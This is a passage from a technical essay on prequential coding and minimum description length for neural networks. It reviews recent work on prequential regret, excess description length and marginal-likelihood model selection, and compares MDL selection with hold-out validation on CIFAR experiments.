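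The prequential code also has the catch-up problem that van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij found in the text of *Dorian Gray*. After about 1,000 examples, the best CIFAR-10 network encoded new labels in fewer bits than a plain list would, but its total code length stayed above the list's until about 5,000. Switching between networks as the sample grew reduced the total from 45,300 bits to 34,600. Switching between shorter and longer training of one network reduced it to 34,900.

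### Prequential regret

A prequential message conveys both the labels and, indirectly, the trained network. Its length minus the bits that the final network would need to encode the same labels should therefore measure what the network has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimates a model's description length this way, as the area between the loss curve and the final loss, but calls the method "not rigorous". *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same measure and interprets a simple model as one that needs few examples to learn.

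Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, set out to justify the subtraction. They define the *prequential regret* as

R = L_preq − L̂,

where L_preq is the prequential code length and L̂ is the final network's total log loss on the training labels. The comparison is with the network that training produced, which need not be the best in its class.

The message encodes only labels, so the proof needs a definition of the weights' code length. If we keep the training images fixed, draw new labels for them from the true source many times, and train a network on each set, we get a distribution T over trained weights. Under T, the weights θ have a code length of −log T(θ).

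Suppose training is deterministic. Let P(y) be the true probability of the labels y given the images, and let Q_θ(y) and Q_preq(y) be the probabilities from the final network and the prequential code. T(y|θ) is the probability that the labels were y, given that training produced θ. The theorem assumes that

Q_θ(y) ≥ T(y|θ).

Then

R = log [Q_θ(y)/Q_preq(y)] ≥ log [T(y|θ)/Q_preq(y)] = −log T(θ) + log [P(y)/Q_preq(y)].

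The last step uses Bayes' rule and the fact that y determines θ. The final term, averaged over the labels, is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. The average regret is therefore at least the average code length of the weights. If training is random, the theorem holds for the net code length, found by subtracting the random bits that the receiver recovers.

According to Yang and colleagues, the assumption is reasonable when a network fits its labels almost perfectly and many other sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails for networks that fit badly or memorise heavily, and nobody can check it directly. The requirement about other labels seems doubtful at full numerical precision, since changing one label normally changes the last digits of some weights. In that case T(y|θ) is one, and no network with nonzero training loss meets the condition.

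This does little harm because T(y|θ) cannot exceed one. The same proof therefore works without the assumption if L_preq replaces R, and the two are nearly equal when L̂ is small.

A bigger limitation is that T already contains the true relation between images and labels. If every photograph determined its label, redrawing the labels would change nothing, so deterministic training would always give the same weights. Their code length would be zero however much the network had learned. The average code length cannot exceed the randomness in the labels. If 1% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong at random, that limit would be about 5,600 bits for 50,000 photographs. The theorem puts the regret above the average code length, which may be far smaller than what people usually mean by a network's description length.

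### From regret to an error bound

Yang and colleagues bound the error on new images using Blum and Langford's PAC-MDL theorem, in which a pool of labelled images is split at random into a training part and a test part. The code must not depend on the split, but T depends on which images are in the training part. They therefore include the split in the message, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They also need a limit on the code length of the actual weights, not just its average, and obtaining it multiplies the average regret by 2/δ, or 40 when δ = 0.05.

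The bits for the split are enough to make the bound vacuous for every network. If there are N possible splits and a labelling is wrong on exactly the images that end up in the test set, the chance of a random split producing that outcome is 1/N. The PAC-MDL theorem rules out an outcome only if its chance is below δ times the message's prior weight, and a message that names the split has a weight of at most 1/N. The bound therefore cannot rule out that the network gets every test image wrong, even if its regret is zero. Mistakes on the training images only make this outcome more probable. The paper's second bound, for random training, includes the same term for the split and is vacuous for the same reason.

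The paper reports no numerical value for either bound. Its evidence that regret is related to error on new data comes from experiments.

### What the correlations measure

Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks, a common design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10. They combined three depths (56, 83 and 110 layers), three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three batch sizes (the number of images per training step). They trained each of the 27 combinations with four random seeds on each of five subsets of 15,000 photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training photographs, varying one setting at a time: depth (from 18 to 152 layers), weight decay or dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). Each prequential code used up to 40 blocks of increasing size.

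They then compared the regret per label with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between performance on test and training data. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in log loss or in error rate. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of 0.25 with the log-loss gap and 0.08 with the error gap. The best alternative, which also uses the information in the network's internal representations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72. The difference was smaller in rank correlation with the log-loss gap, at 0.88 for the regret and 0.85 for the best alternative. Another rank measure implies that ranking networks by regret gave the same order as ranking them by error gap for about 84% of pairs. These figures exclude networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less. The correlations on CIFAR-100 were similarly strong.

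Some of this correlation is built into the definitions. Adding and subtracting the test loss gives

R/n = (test loss − training loss) + (L_preq/n − test loss).

The first bracket is the generalisation gap in log loss, so the regret contains the quantity it is meant to predict. Suppose the prequential code takes 8,000 bits for 10,000 labels, and the final network has a loss of 0.1 bits per label on the training data and 0.5 on test data. The regret is 7,000 bits, and the gap accounts for 4,000 of them. The correlation between the regret and the gap will be high unless the rest of the regret varies a lot from one network to another.

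The regret can still be a useful prediction, because computing it does not require a test set. But L_preq scores each network on labels it has not yet been trained on. In the last of the 40 blocks, a network trained on about 88% of the sample predicts the other 12%, just as in hold-out validation. The experiments therefore confirm that performance on labels held back from training predicts performance on test labels, but they do not establish that networks generalise *because* their weights have a short description. A comparison with a plain hold-out estimate of the gap would have been informative, but the paper compares the regret only with estimates of information.

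A network can also have a small gap and a high error. Three CIFAR-100 networks with too much weight decay had a training accuracy below 25%, yet their gaps were small and their regrets were negative. Choosing the network with the lowest regret would have picked one of them. MDL compares the total L_preq, which also counts how badly a network fits.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on test data instead of training data:

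EDL = L_preq − n × (test loss).

This is n times the second bracket above, or 3,000 bits in the example. They want to know whether fine-tuning teaches a language model a new ability or brings out one it already had, so they need to count only what carries over to new data.

The two measures differ on random labels. A network that memorises random labels for ten classes has a regret of about 3.32 bits per label, because it could not predict the labels before training on them and fits them perfectly afterwards. Its excess description length is about zero if it still gives new images equal probabilities for all ten classes. If memorising has made it overconfident, its test loss is higher and the excess is negative. The proof that the excess is never negative on average does not cover this case, because it assumes that no training step raises the expected loss on new data.

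An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve. That loss is usually unknown, whereas Donoway and colleagues can compute their measure from just a training log and a test set. Their measure depends on how common an input is, so a rule that saves one bit on 10% of inputs lowers the expected loss by only 0.1 bits per example.

The size of the excess does not show which network is better, because it is near zero both for a pretrained network that already does the task well and for a network that cannot learn the task.

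### Does the shortest code pick the better network?

Choosing by MDL means picking the network with the shortest total code, and the choice depends heavily on which code is used. On CIFAR-10, the variational code was shortest for a small network with 62% to 67% accuracy, while the prequential code was shortest for a network with 93% accuracy. The comparison covered only a few networks, and the larger ones had no good variational code.

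*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, by Lotfi and colleagues, examined the marginal likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the code length of the Bayesian mixture. In one example, the true curve was a sum of waves with frequencies from 1 to 9, and the higher frequencies were weaker. They compared a class with all nine frequencies to one with only the first three, using the same wide prior for every coefficient. With 100 noisy points, the smaller class's code was 36 bits shorter, although the larger class had been predicting better since about the fiftieth point. The smaller class had the shorter total code until 297 points.

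The prior was partly responsible, because it gave strong high-frequency waves at least as much probability as strong low-frequency ones. With a prior that matched the true pattern, the larger class predicted well at every sample size. A wide prior lengthens the code even when it hardly affects the final predictions. Making a prior 1,000 times wider adds about 10 bits for each parameter that the data determine.

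In networks with many weights, such additions can determine the ranking. Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior on the weights, architectures with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test images. As they widened the prior, the correlation became negative, although test accuracy barely changed. They could only approximate the marginal likelihood, by fitting a Gaussian around one solution, and this approximation itself penalises large networks heavily. The results are therefore at least as much evidence against the approximation as against the exact code length.

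Their partial remedy is the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which leaves out the first part of the prequential sum:

−log p(later data | earlier data).

The earlier data turn the wide prior into a posterior, and only the later data count towards the score. This measure favoured the class with nine frequencies and correlated positively with accuracy for both wide and narrow priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the agreement between the measure and accuracy.

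Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replied that the conditional version can also prefer the worse model, because it still adds up losses while the model is learning. Suppose one model has a prior that suits the data but a class that lies far from the source, while another has a poor prior and a better class. The first can have the lower total over the scored part of the learning curve even after the second has begun to predict better. Kirsch demonstrates this failure on a simple task with two possible outcomes. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids the problem by averaging the loss on each point given all the others.

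Dropping the early data does not prevent overfitting when the user searches through many priors. A prior concentrated on one badly overfitted network gives the data a high marginal likelihood. MDL deals with this by requiring the sender to state which prior she used. Naming one of 25 architectures takes 4.6 bits, but naming a prior built around one particular network could take as many bits as encoding its weights.

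### Training for a short description

One can train a network to have a short description instead of measuring its description length after training. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) minimises the bits needed to encode the network plus its log loss on the data, which is the length of Rissanen's two-part code with λ = 1.

The usual penalties on the size or number of weights do not measure description length. The weights 0.5 and 0.4837 are about the same size, but the second takes more digits to state. In principle, a network could store an entire text in the digits of a single weight, which would increase the code length but not a penalty on the number of weights.

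Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, cannot directly minimise a sum of digits because the sum changes in jumps, whereas the length of a variational code changes smoothly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that every two-part code is equivalent to a variational code whose posterior puts all its weight on one model. Switching to variational codes therefore loses nothing in principle, but Blier and Ollivier's results suggest that finding a good posterior is the hard part.

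### Prequential coding or a hold-out set?

Hold-out validation takes one training run per candidate, and perhaps another to retrain the winner on all the data. Prequential coding takes more computing if the network has to be retrained for each block. Yang and colleagues' schedule, which makes fewer passes through the data for small blocks, requires about six times as much computing as the final training run. A typical CIFAR-10 run took 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. Blier and Ollivier's doubling schedule requires less computing. If every network makes the same number of passes, the 13 training runs together process about 1.6 times as many examples as one run on the full data.

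Computing the prequential code length takes almost no extra computation for a model that sees each example only once. The training log already contains the loss on each batch before the model learns from that batch, and the sum of these losses is the code length.

Prequential coding and hold-out validation can select different networks because the prequential code length includes losses on the early labels, which hold-out validation ignores. Suppose a large network loses 0.5 bits more per label than a small one on the first 10,000 labels, and 0.1 bits less on every label after that. At 50,000 labels its total code is still 1,000 bits longer, so prequential coding selects the small network. A hold-out set of 5,000 labels would favour the large one by about 500 bits.

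The hold-out result is the better guide for someone who already has the data and wants to predict new cases, because the early losses no longer matter. The total code length matters more if predictions count while the network is still learning, as when data arrive day by day, or if the user will have to retrain the network on small samples. A prequential code provides both measures, because its last block is a hold-out test. In the doubling schedule for CIFAR-10, that test covers 9,040 photographs.
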